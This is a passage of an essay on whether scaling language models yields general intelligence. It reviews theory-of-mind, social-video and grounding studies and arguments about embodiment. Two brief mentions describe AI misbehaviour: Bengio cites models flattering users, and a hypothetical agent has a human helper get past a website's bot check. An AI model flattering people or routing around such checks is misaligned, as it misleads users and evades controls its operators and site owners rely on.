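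A video keeps gaze and timing, which a transcript loses almost entirely, but no camera records the grip force in the jar example. Gaze and timing are therefore a good reason to doubt that text is enough, but not to doubt that a model could learn from a great deal of video. Only the argument about taking part applies to every kind of recording.

### Beliefs described in text

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a false-belief story. In the classic version, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. At about age four, children usually begin to understand that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard.

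*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers first tried such stories on language models. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new ones, so that the models could not have memorized them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then showed that such successes could be fragile. In one familiar story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still often said the person would believe it held chocolate.

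Newer models do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new stories based on Ullman's changes, because his originals may have been in the models' training data. It has two stories for each of seven kinds of change. On the ten stories for five of those kinds, Claude got full marks when it reasoned before answering, but only half marks on six of them when it didn't.

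On the other two kinds, nearly every model failed. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves it onto a suitcase. Because the flower is on top of the suitcase, not inside it, Adu should see it on walking in. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and called the story a "classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suspect that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. If so, the models struggled more with working out what Adu could see than with reasoning about beliefs.

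Relying on published psychology findings can also lead a model to wrong predictions about people. One experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story in which Alice puts her violin in one of four containers and her sister moves it to another. The researchers asked GPT-5 what share of people would expect Alice to look in the original container. It predicted 80–85%, but the real share was 59–71%, because people's own knowledge of where the violin is affects their answers. In about half of its reasoning traces, GPT-5 cited published findings, which mostly come from simpler stories with two containers.

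On some broader tests, models now match or beat people. *CoMMET* (2026) counts a story as solved only if every question about it is answered correctly. GPT-5.4 solved 87.5% of the stories that were complete in text, and people solved 81.0%. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) finds that frontier models still score well below people when the stories have longer chains of events, more characters or pictures. The models' scores rose substantially when a separate program tracked who did what, so part of the difficulty is following events.

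*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf et al., 2026) tested whether models could create beliefs in others, not just report them. A model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. It could let Liam see her there, send him out and then move her. GPT-5 succeeded at about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. But its success rate varied more than theirs across the five settings, which included a hotel, a hospital and a wedding reception. The standard deviation was nearly five percentage points for GPT-5 and about one for people.

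Slater and colleagues also turned each task into written questions. Of 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 passed 74 only by acting and 62 only by answering questions. So a model's answers about beliefs are a poor guide to how well it can use them. The test is easier than real social life in one respect, because the characters always go where the model sends them.

Researchers have also begun to look inside the models. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) mainly studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One group of its components detects a mismatch between a representation and the present state of the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. The researchers' comparisons included photographs that were out of date in the same way as Maxi's belief, such as one taken before someone moved the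 furniture. They conclude that general mechanisms account for much of the models' performance, but leave open whether the models also have some that are specific to beliefs.

Scale seems to help. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott et al., 2026) tested 41 open models, and the larger ones were more sensitive to what a character could know, according to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). Believers in scaling therefore have a good case when it comes to text.

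### What Isik's group found in short videos

Leyla Isik's group at Johns Hopkins University tested whether the same is true of seeing. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 three-second clips of people doing things together. At least ten people had rated each clip for features such as how far apart the people were, whether they were communicating, and how pleasant the scene was. Four other people had watched the clips in a brain scanner.

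The team compared 348 image models, eight video models and about twenty language models. The language models couldn't watch the clips, so they received one-sentence captions written by people. The researchers used each model's internal activity rather than its answers to questions. For each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the human ratings of 200 clips from this activity, then used the formula to predict the ratings of the other 50. A model scored well if these predictions correlated with the human ratings about as closely as the raters agreed with one another.

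Image models came closest to human ratings of physical features, such as the size of the scene and the distance between people. Language models did best on every rating of actions, social interaction or emotion, though most still fell short of the level of agreement between people. Video models were best at predicting activity in several of the brain regions that process moving social scenes, where language models did poorly. No model matched both the ratings and the brain data, and image models with more parameters did no better than smaller ones.

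The language models' success is weaker evidence for text than it looks, because the people who wrote the captions had already watched and interpreted the scenes. A caption such as "two people are talking" nearly answers whether they are communicating. Levine's point that text contains the results of human thinking also applies to social scenes.

The study is also a poor guide to current models, because it included no frontier multimodal model and only eight models that processed video. The group's follow-up, *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025), finds that the three-dimensional positions of people's bodies carry much of the useful information. Software can estimate these positions from ordinary video, which suggests that the image models missed information that recordings contain.

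### Current models on social video

*FriendBench* tests whether models can tell friends from strangers. Each of its 96 clips is 20 seconds of two people discussing a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Half of the pairs had met before, so guessing would score 50%. All the pairs were playing the same game, so the topic gives almost no clue to whether they know each other. Girard and colleagues gave the clips to 26 models and about 280 people, as a transcript, as sound, or as video with sound.

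| | Transcript | Sound | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 49.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote of the people | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Best model | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The best model beat the average person every time, and with only 96 clips, its differences from the majority vote could be due to chance. But people did better when they could see the pair, while the models' best score stayed the same. Gemini Pro, the best model with sound alone, fell to 57.3% when the picture was added. The best video model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, tended to answer that pairs were strangers. It recognized 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the pairs who knew each other. The majority vote was right at least 70% of the time for both groups.

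Multimodal models have had similar trouble with pictures of social scenes in other tests. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026) had seven models play characters in scenes from the sitcom *Friends*. The models used facial expressions and other visible cues less well when given the images than when given a written description.

Conversations between several people are harder still. *MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on group conversations, many filmed by a camera that one participant wore. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 66.4% on the main tasks. It scored 74.5% on questions such as whom a speaker is addressing or who "she" is, but 46.9% on how the interaction changes. When a speaker turned from the camera wearer to someone else, it identified the change only 13.7% of the time. It also tended to assume that the wearer was involved, and did so wrongly in 101 of 150 cases.

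In *AIRIS*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's robotics laboratory tested whether models can tell when to respond. They asked 45 models 8,000 questions about first-person videos, and for most questions the models saw the video only up to the moment in question. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best overall, scoring 93.6% on noticing whom and what people were attending to but 56.9% on what they intended. When there was not yet enough evidence to tell what someone intended, the right answer was to wait, but Gemini guessed a specific intention 42% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%.

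The benchmark's strictest measure requires a model to decide whether to respond, in what way and with which action or words, and to get all of it right. No model scored above 14.7%. Even that may flatter them. At least eight models scored exactly 14.4%, as they would if staying out were right in 14.4% of cases and they always stayed out. A separate measure of deciding whether to respond supports this. It averages one score for responding and one for staying out, and if p is the share of cases where staying out is right, a model that always stays out gets

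p/(1 + p) = 0.144/1.144 = 0.126

Three of the eight models scored exactly 0.126. So on this measure, the best of 45 models did barely better than a machine that never responds to anyone. The score would be easier to interpret alongside a human score, because two sensible people might respond to the same gesture differently.

### The scaling side's reply

Defenders of scaling can point to how quickly the text results improved. GPT-3.5 failed a theory-of-mind test when Ullman made the bag in it transparent, but within about three years, models that reason before answering could handle most changes of that kind. Performance on video may be at an earlier stage.

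The strongest evidence for this reply is in *MSIU-Bench*, where Du and colleagues trained four small open models on labelled clips and raised their scores on the main tasks by 25 to 31 points. Gemma 4's 12-billion-parameter version went from 32.9% to 70.7% on questions about how an interaction changes, far above Gemini 4 Argon. The models learned this from recordings, without taking part in any interaction. But the training and test clips come from the same collections, possibly even the same conversations, so the gains may not carry over to new groups of people. One of the four models, D-ORCA, improved by less than six points at matching words to the person who said them.

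Increasing model size alone helped less. In the video-SALMONN 2 Pro family, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion one overall, 45.7% to 41.9%, but did worse on changes in the interaction, 22.7% to 37.9%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help in *AIRIS* either. It lowered one Qwen model's overall score by 6.4 points and made all three models that Zhou and colleagues compared worse at judging intentions as the scene unfolded. They suspect that models rely on language to make up for what they can't see.

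Supporters of scaling can also reply that models already take part in social life, since they talk with huge numbers of people. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a way to train models on these conversations, using each person's earlier messages and their reactions to the model's answers. The method beat strong baselines at giving individual users what they wanted. The researchers used a fixed set of past conversations, but expect major gains from a model that keeps updating as people talk to it.

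Learning from people's reactions answers much of Choi's complaint, because people are reacting to the model's own words. It leaves out gaze, and typed messages carry little information about timing, though voice and video calls could supply both. Models can also learn the wrong lesson from people's reactions. At Davos, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, cited models' flattery of users as an example of behavior that nobody chose. He also warned that earlier safety tests may no longer apply to a model that keeps learning after release.

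Claim (b) allows for reinforcement learning, so it can accommodate some learning from conversation. It would be in doubt only if models had to learn about people mainly from live interaction instead of recorded media.

### How to test whether participation is needed

The benchmarks above can't settle this, because they use recordings, written stories or characters who follow instructions. Even *SocialOmni* (2026), which tests whether a model can judge when to join a conversation, runs offline and doesn't measure how fast the model responds.

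A better experiment would start with two copies of one multimodal model. The first would talk with people over video and learn from how they react to it. The second would use the same amount of computing power to train on recordings of those conversations. Both would then talk with new people, who wouldn't know which copy they were talking to. These conversations would include moments when the model should wait, since current models are weak at that.

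If the second copy did as well as the first, or caught up after several times as many recordings, then taking part would reduce the data needed but wouldn't be necessary. If it levelled off well below the first copy no matter how many recordings it got, the critics would be right that social understanding needs participation. Neither copy would need a robot body, because a face and a voice on a screen would be enough.

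## Does general intelligence require physical skill?

In July 2026, Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, said that AI models already beat most people on most problems that a person can solve on paper. LeCun, also at NYU, replied that machines still lack the physical skills of a house cat and can't do chores that a ten-year-old can. Both claims can be true, because Wilson was talking about problems on paper and LeCun about physical tasks.

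The proofs of 2026 support Wilson, and his "most" leaves room for exceptions such as BabyVision's tangled lines, printed puzzles that people still solve more reliably than models do. The simulated humanoid test supports LeCun. Nine models controlling the humanoid got five dishes into a rack in 90 attempts, a job most ten-year-olds could manage. A system that can do 95% of the tasks people do on paper and 10% of those they do with their hands would score 86.5% on a test with 90 paper tasks and 10 manual ones, but 52.5% if half the tasks were manual. Whether the system counts as general depends on the mix, and no experiment can settle what the mix should be.

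LeCun's view complicates his answer, because he doesn't think people are general either. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, reply that real brains have little of these and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They sort definitions of AGI partly by whether a system must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it. They also cite a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. A machine that failed this test at first but learned to pass it two days later would do badly on the first kind of definition and quite well on the second.

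### Grounding without a body

Some researchers accept that symbols need grounding in a world outside them but deny that this world has to be physical. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. They count a system as intelligent if it has four properties and argue that software could have all four.

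| Property | Does it need grounding? | Why it doesn't need a body |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes. Symbols alone don't make one state better than another. | Survival is a long, hard goal, and a digital world could set an equally hard one. |
| Prediction | No. Language models predict text from its statistics. | Any digital signal will do. |
| Understanding causes | Yes. The agent has to act and see what changes. | The environment needs consistent rules, which software can have. |
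| Learning from experience | Yes. Something outside has to mark results as good or bad. | Programs have learned chess and Go by trial and error. |

They then imagine a language model with tools, files for memory and internet access, and give it the goal of earning a certain amount of money. It could sell code fixes, build small programs and drop whatever earns least. A human helper follows its instructions, for instance to get past a website's bot check, but contributes no ideas.

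The helper weakens the example because the agent can use the helper's body whenever it needs one. The argument also depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. Ma and Narayanan grant that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. They therefore accept LeCun's point about chores and dispute only whether physical skill counts as part of intelligence.

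Kadambi and colleagues would object to the row on motivation. They argue that signals from inside the body differ in kind from data about the outside world, because an organism must keep them within narrow limits to survive. They cite experiments in which artificial agents helped one another only when their internal states were linked. But if artificial agents can have such states, the experiments support giving machines something to protect more than they support giving them a body.

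Ma and Narayanan also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 suggest that they conceded too much. A proof checker is a digital environment with perfectly consistent rules, and systems can practise in it without a body. Reinforcement learning and tool use also give frontier models much of the interaction that intelligence requires on this argument. If the argument is sound, it therefore favours claim (b), pretraining plus reinforcement learning and tools, over pretraining alone.

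### Chalmers's thinkers without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers asked a more basic question in January 2023, in an address to the American Philosophical Association. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines this argument:

1. Language models have no senses.
2. Real thinking requires senses, at present or in the past.
3. Therefore language models don't really think.

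Chalmers doubts the first premise, since text input might count as a kind of sense, but he mainly disputes the second. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had senses or mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something close to this, a man created in mid-air who sees nothing and whose limbs don't touch, but who would still affirm that he exists. Chalmers imagines an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. He argues that if we can coherently imagine such a system, it is possible unless some deeper fact about thinking rules it out.

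Chalmers looks for such a fact in five theories that tie thought to the senses, the environment, tools, the body or action. Each theory has a weak version, in which some thought depends on the factor in question, and a strong version, in which all thought does. It is plausible that the concept of red depends partly on seeing, but much less plausible that the concept of two does. Only the strong versions would rule out a pure thinker, and he finds little support for any of them.

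A pure thinker could have concepts such as "I", "cause" and "law". If it could also use language, it could think about Barack Obama, because other people's use of the name would connect it to him. But it could not fully grasp the concepts "red", "painful" or "loud", or what it is to walk or dance, and it would not know how to ride a bicycle. It might understand space only as mathematics. Chalmers compares the pure thinker to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room.

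Being able to imagine something is weak evidence that it could exist, and Chalmers calls his arguments "far from conclusive". Proofs produced by language models are now better evidence that abstract competence doesn't need a body, though they don't show that the models have thoughts in his sense. His argument also doesn't count against LeCun's example, since a pure thinker lacks most of the concepts involved in doing the dishes.

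Proponents of embodied cognition reply that human thought is not so separate from the body. Kadambi and colleagues give the example of someone asking "Where is the salt?" at a dinner table. To understand the question, a person draws on where they are sitting, how a hand would reach the salt and what the speaker wants. Words like "grasp" also engage brain circuits for the action itself. Chalmers can accept this because his claim is about possible thinkers, not people in particular. To refute him, proponents would have to show that a system without these connections thinks worse.

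*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compares what abstract nouns bring to mind for people and for models. The researchers gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four things that each brought to mind. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Another model sorted the answers into senses and movement, inner states, social life and word associations. The researchers then checked, for example, whether the nouns that evoked emotions in people also did so in the models. The best correlation was about 0.38, while they estimate that two groups of people would reach 0.97. Models relied more on word associations and mentioned feelings less than people did, and bigger models weren't reliably closer to people. Translation may account for part of the gap, because the people responded to German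 words and the models to English ones, but a second experiment with other words and categories found a similar gap, with 0.37 against 0.92.

When asked to rate words directly on such dimensions, models came within about 0.1 of human agreement, and larger models did better. So models can identify the emotional side of an abstract word when asked, but they don't bring it up the way people do. This difference hasn't stopped models from surpassing people in mathematics, though it may matter more in a conversation about grief.

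### Helen Keller

Both sides cite Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. People who expect language to be enough point out that she learned most of what she knew about the world through words. Thorbecke cites her for the other side in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language* (2026). In Keller's account of learning the word "water", her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled it into one hand while a "wonderful cool something" flowed over her skin, so she was connecting the word to a sensation.

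Helen Keller's case gives little support to either side. She had touch, smell, taste and the sense of her own body, and Chalmers notes that she was not deaf and blind from birth. Like the blind children who learn to use colour words, she was therefore never in the position of a text-only model. But her case can't show that touch was essential to meaning either, because the letters also reached her through touch, and its contribution as a sensation can't be separated from its contribution as a channel for language.

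### What text teaches on its own

Language models make a cleaner test because researchers know which ones learned only from text. Psychologists have mapped how similar colours look to people, and *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared that map with the vectors that text-only models assign to 18 common colour words. Colours that look alike tended to have similar vectors. The match was modest (BERT, one of the models, reached a correlation of 0.26), but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Larger models matched better than smaller ones.

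The evidence for space is stronger. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed the names of almost 40,000 places to Llama-2 and fitted a linear formula to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. For the largest version of the model, the formula explained 91% of the variation in the positions of places left out of the fitting. For places within New York City, it explained only 36%. When the researchers left out a whole country, the average error more than doubled. The formula still tended to put that country in the right direction from the others, but in the wrong spot. The model seems to have learned how places lie relative to one another, while the fitting supplied some of the coordinates.

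*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how such maps can come from text. How often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers prove that this regularity is enough to arrange the months in a circle inside a simple language model, and the circle can survive even after they delete every sentence that mentions two months. Patterns in text therefore reflect how things are arranged in the world. They reflect distances and forces much more weakly, which fits the spatial tests, where models reproduced the layout of a scene better than its measurements.

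Othello allows a stricter test because its rules are known exactly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found that their network predicted an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, against 93% before training. It did almost as well when trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so it hadn't just memorized games. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a linear formula can recover the board position from the network's activity if each disc is labeled "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

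Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models. All of them learned the layout of the board, which they present as a counterexample to the claim that a system trained on one medium can't ground its symbols. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row for real tournament games, more than a fifth of their attempts were illegal. All seven did worse on this task if they had trained on ordinary text first, so general knowledge from language didn't help even with a small, fully specified world, at least for models of that size. Othello is also an easy case for text because a list of moves fully determines the position, whereas a description of a kitchen is incomplete.

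Text-only models may hold more sensory information than they normally use. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) found that telling such a model to "see" or "hear" makes its internal activity more like that of models trained on images or sound.

### Where the match is weakest, and what images changed

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used a large set of words to test the limits of what models can learn from text. They took existing human ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales and had four models rate the same words. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience a thing through a particular sense, such as a flower through smell, and five measured how much they experience it through actions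 of a particular body part.

The table shows the number of scales on which the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Trained on images | Emotion, size and similar (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Bodily action (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
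| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Malik would predict this order, with bodily action the hardest to learn from words. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom write about their movements, and that ideas about movement may depend more on having a body. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most tied to sight. The strength of a scale's link to sight explained about 70% of the variation in the improvement, compared with 26% for Google's two models. This suggests that images helped, though GPT-4 was also newer and better in many other ways, and all four models are now old.

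Training on human ratings can also help close this gap. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on such ratings. Although GPT-4o-mini accepts images, its original ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight had no useful relation to the human ones (the correlation was −0.08). Fine-tuning raised the correlation between its overall pattern of similarities between English words and people's from 0.19 to 0.72. Training only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved its ratings of movement in English. But training on similar knowledge in question-and-answer form hardly improved the ratings, so the model had learned a particular task more than a general sense of the body.

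All these experiments measure what a model can report about human experience. A model could learn that "knead" scores high for hands and low for feet without getting any better at kneading dough.

Images seem to have done even less for abstract thought. Chalmers notes that the text-only and image-trained versions of GPT-4 got almost the same scores on standard exams. He expects that, in general, pictures won't improve a powerful model's answers to written questions if it receives the same information as text. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that multimodal training doesn't close the gap they had identified. These findings support Wilson, since most of what a model needs for problems on paper seems to be in the text already. They also weaken the hope that adding pictures would supply the missing contact with the physical world.

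### Could physical skill come second?

Defenders of scaling can also answer LeCun's point about chores by granting that today's systems lack physical skill and arguing that it will come later, because a system that is strong in mathematics, programming and research can work on robotics as it works on anything else. Chalmers gives this argument some support when he says that the representations of text-only models have proved surprisingly easy to adapt for bodily action with brief training. The strength of the argument depends on what is holding robots back.

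If the obstacle to physical skill is algorithms, these systems can do much to overcome it, because they are good at producing better training methods and code. Models that program better already tend to control robots better. These systems can also do part of the work of simulation, since a simulator is a program, and Gemini 4 Argon has already built one for a robot to practise in. But a simulated bottle cap is only as accurate as its figures for friction and for how much the plastic bends, and someone has to measure those on real caps.

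Hardware is further away. Junghee Ryu, who runs the robotics start-up RLWRLD, told Thorbecke that robot hands and the models that control them have to develop together. Ryu sells technology for five-fingered hands, but he has a point. Even if an AI system could design a better fingertip sensor in an afternoon, a factory would still have to make it and a laboratory would have to test it until it wore out. Recordings of contact are also slow to make. Research can reduce how many a robot needs and find cheaper ways to collect them, but each one takes as long as the hand movement it records.

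Testing may be the most stubborn obstacle. To be 95% confident that a robot ruins fewer than one table-clearing in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. Checking a mathematical proof with software doesn't require such repeated trials. At ten minutes per attempt, one robot would need three weeks of work around the clock, and any important change to its controller could mean starting again. Buying more robots would speed this up, and a hundred could finish in five hours. More intelligence can help choose which attempts are worth making, but it doesn't shorten them.

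The formula that Tadepalli applied to AI research gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Nobody has measured whether its exponent of 0.55 for research labour also holds for robotics, with trials on real robots in place of computing power. If it does, ten times as much research labour with the same number of robots would speed up progress only about 3.5 times, though that would still be a dramatic change for robotics.

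Past forecasts are a reason for caution. Thorbecke reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry better than people by about 2022, while the 2024 edition of the survey put the date at 2030, so the expected wait was still about six years. However, the respondents had not yet seen AI systems do original research, so the survey provides little evidence about whether such systems will break this pattern.

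If they do, robots will be able to do the chores LeCun describes, but that may not vindicate (b). A robot controller designed by an AI system would probably still learn from simulated practice, recorded touch and thousands of real attempts, and much of that is the kind of experience the critics said was missing. Its success would support (c), the claim that some learned system at large scale is enough. Whether the designer would itself count as generally intelligent depends on whether general intelligence requires doing a task or only being able to learn it. One could test the ability to learn directly by giving a system that has never had a body an unfamiliar robot, a kitchen and a fixed number of hours, and timing how long it takes to make coffee.
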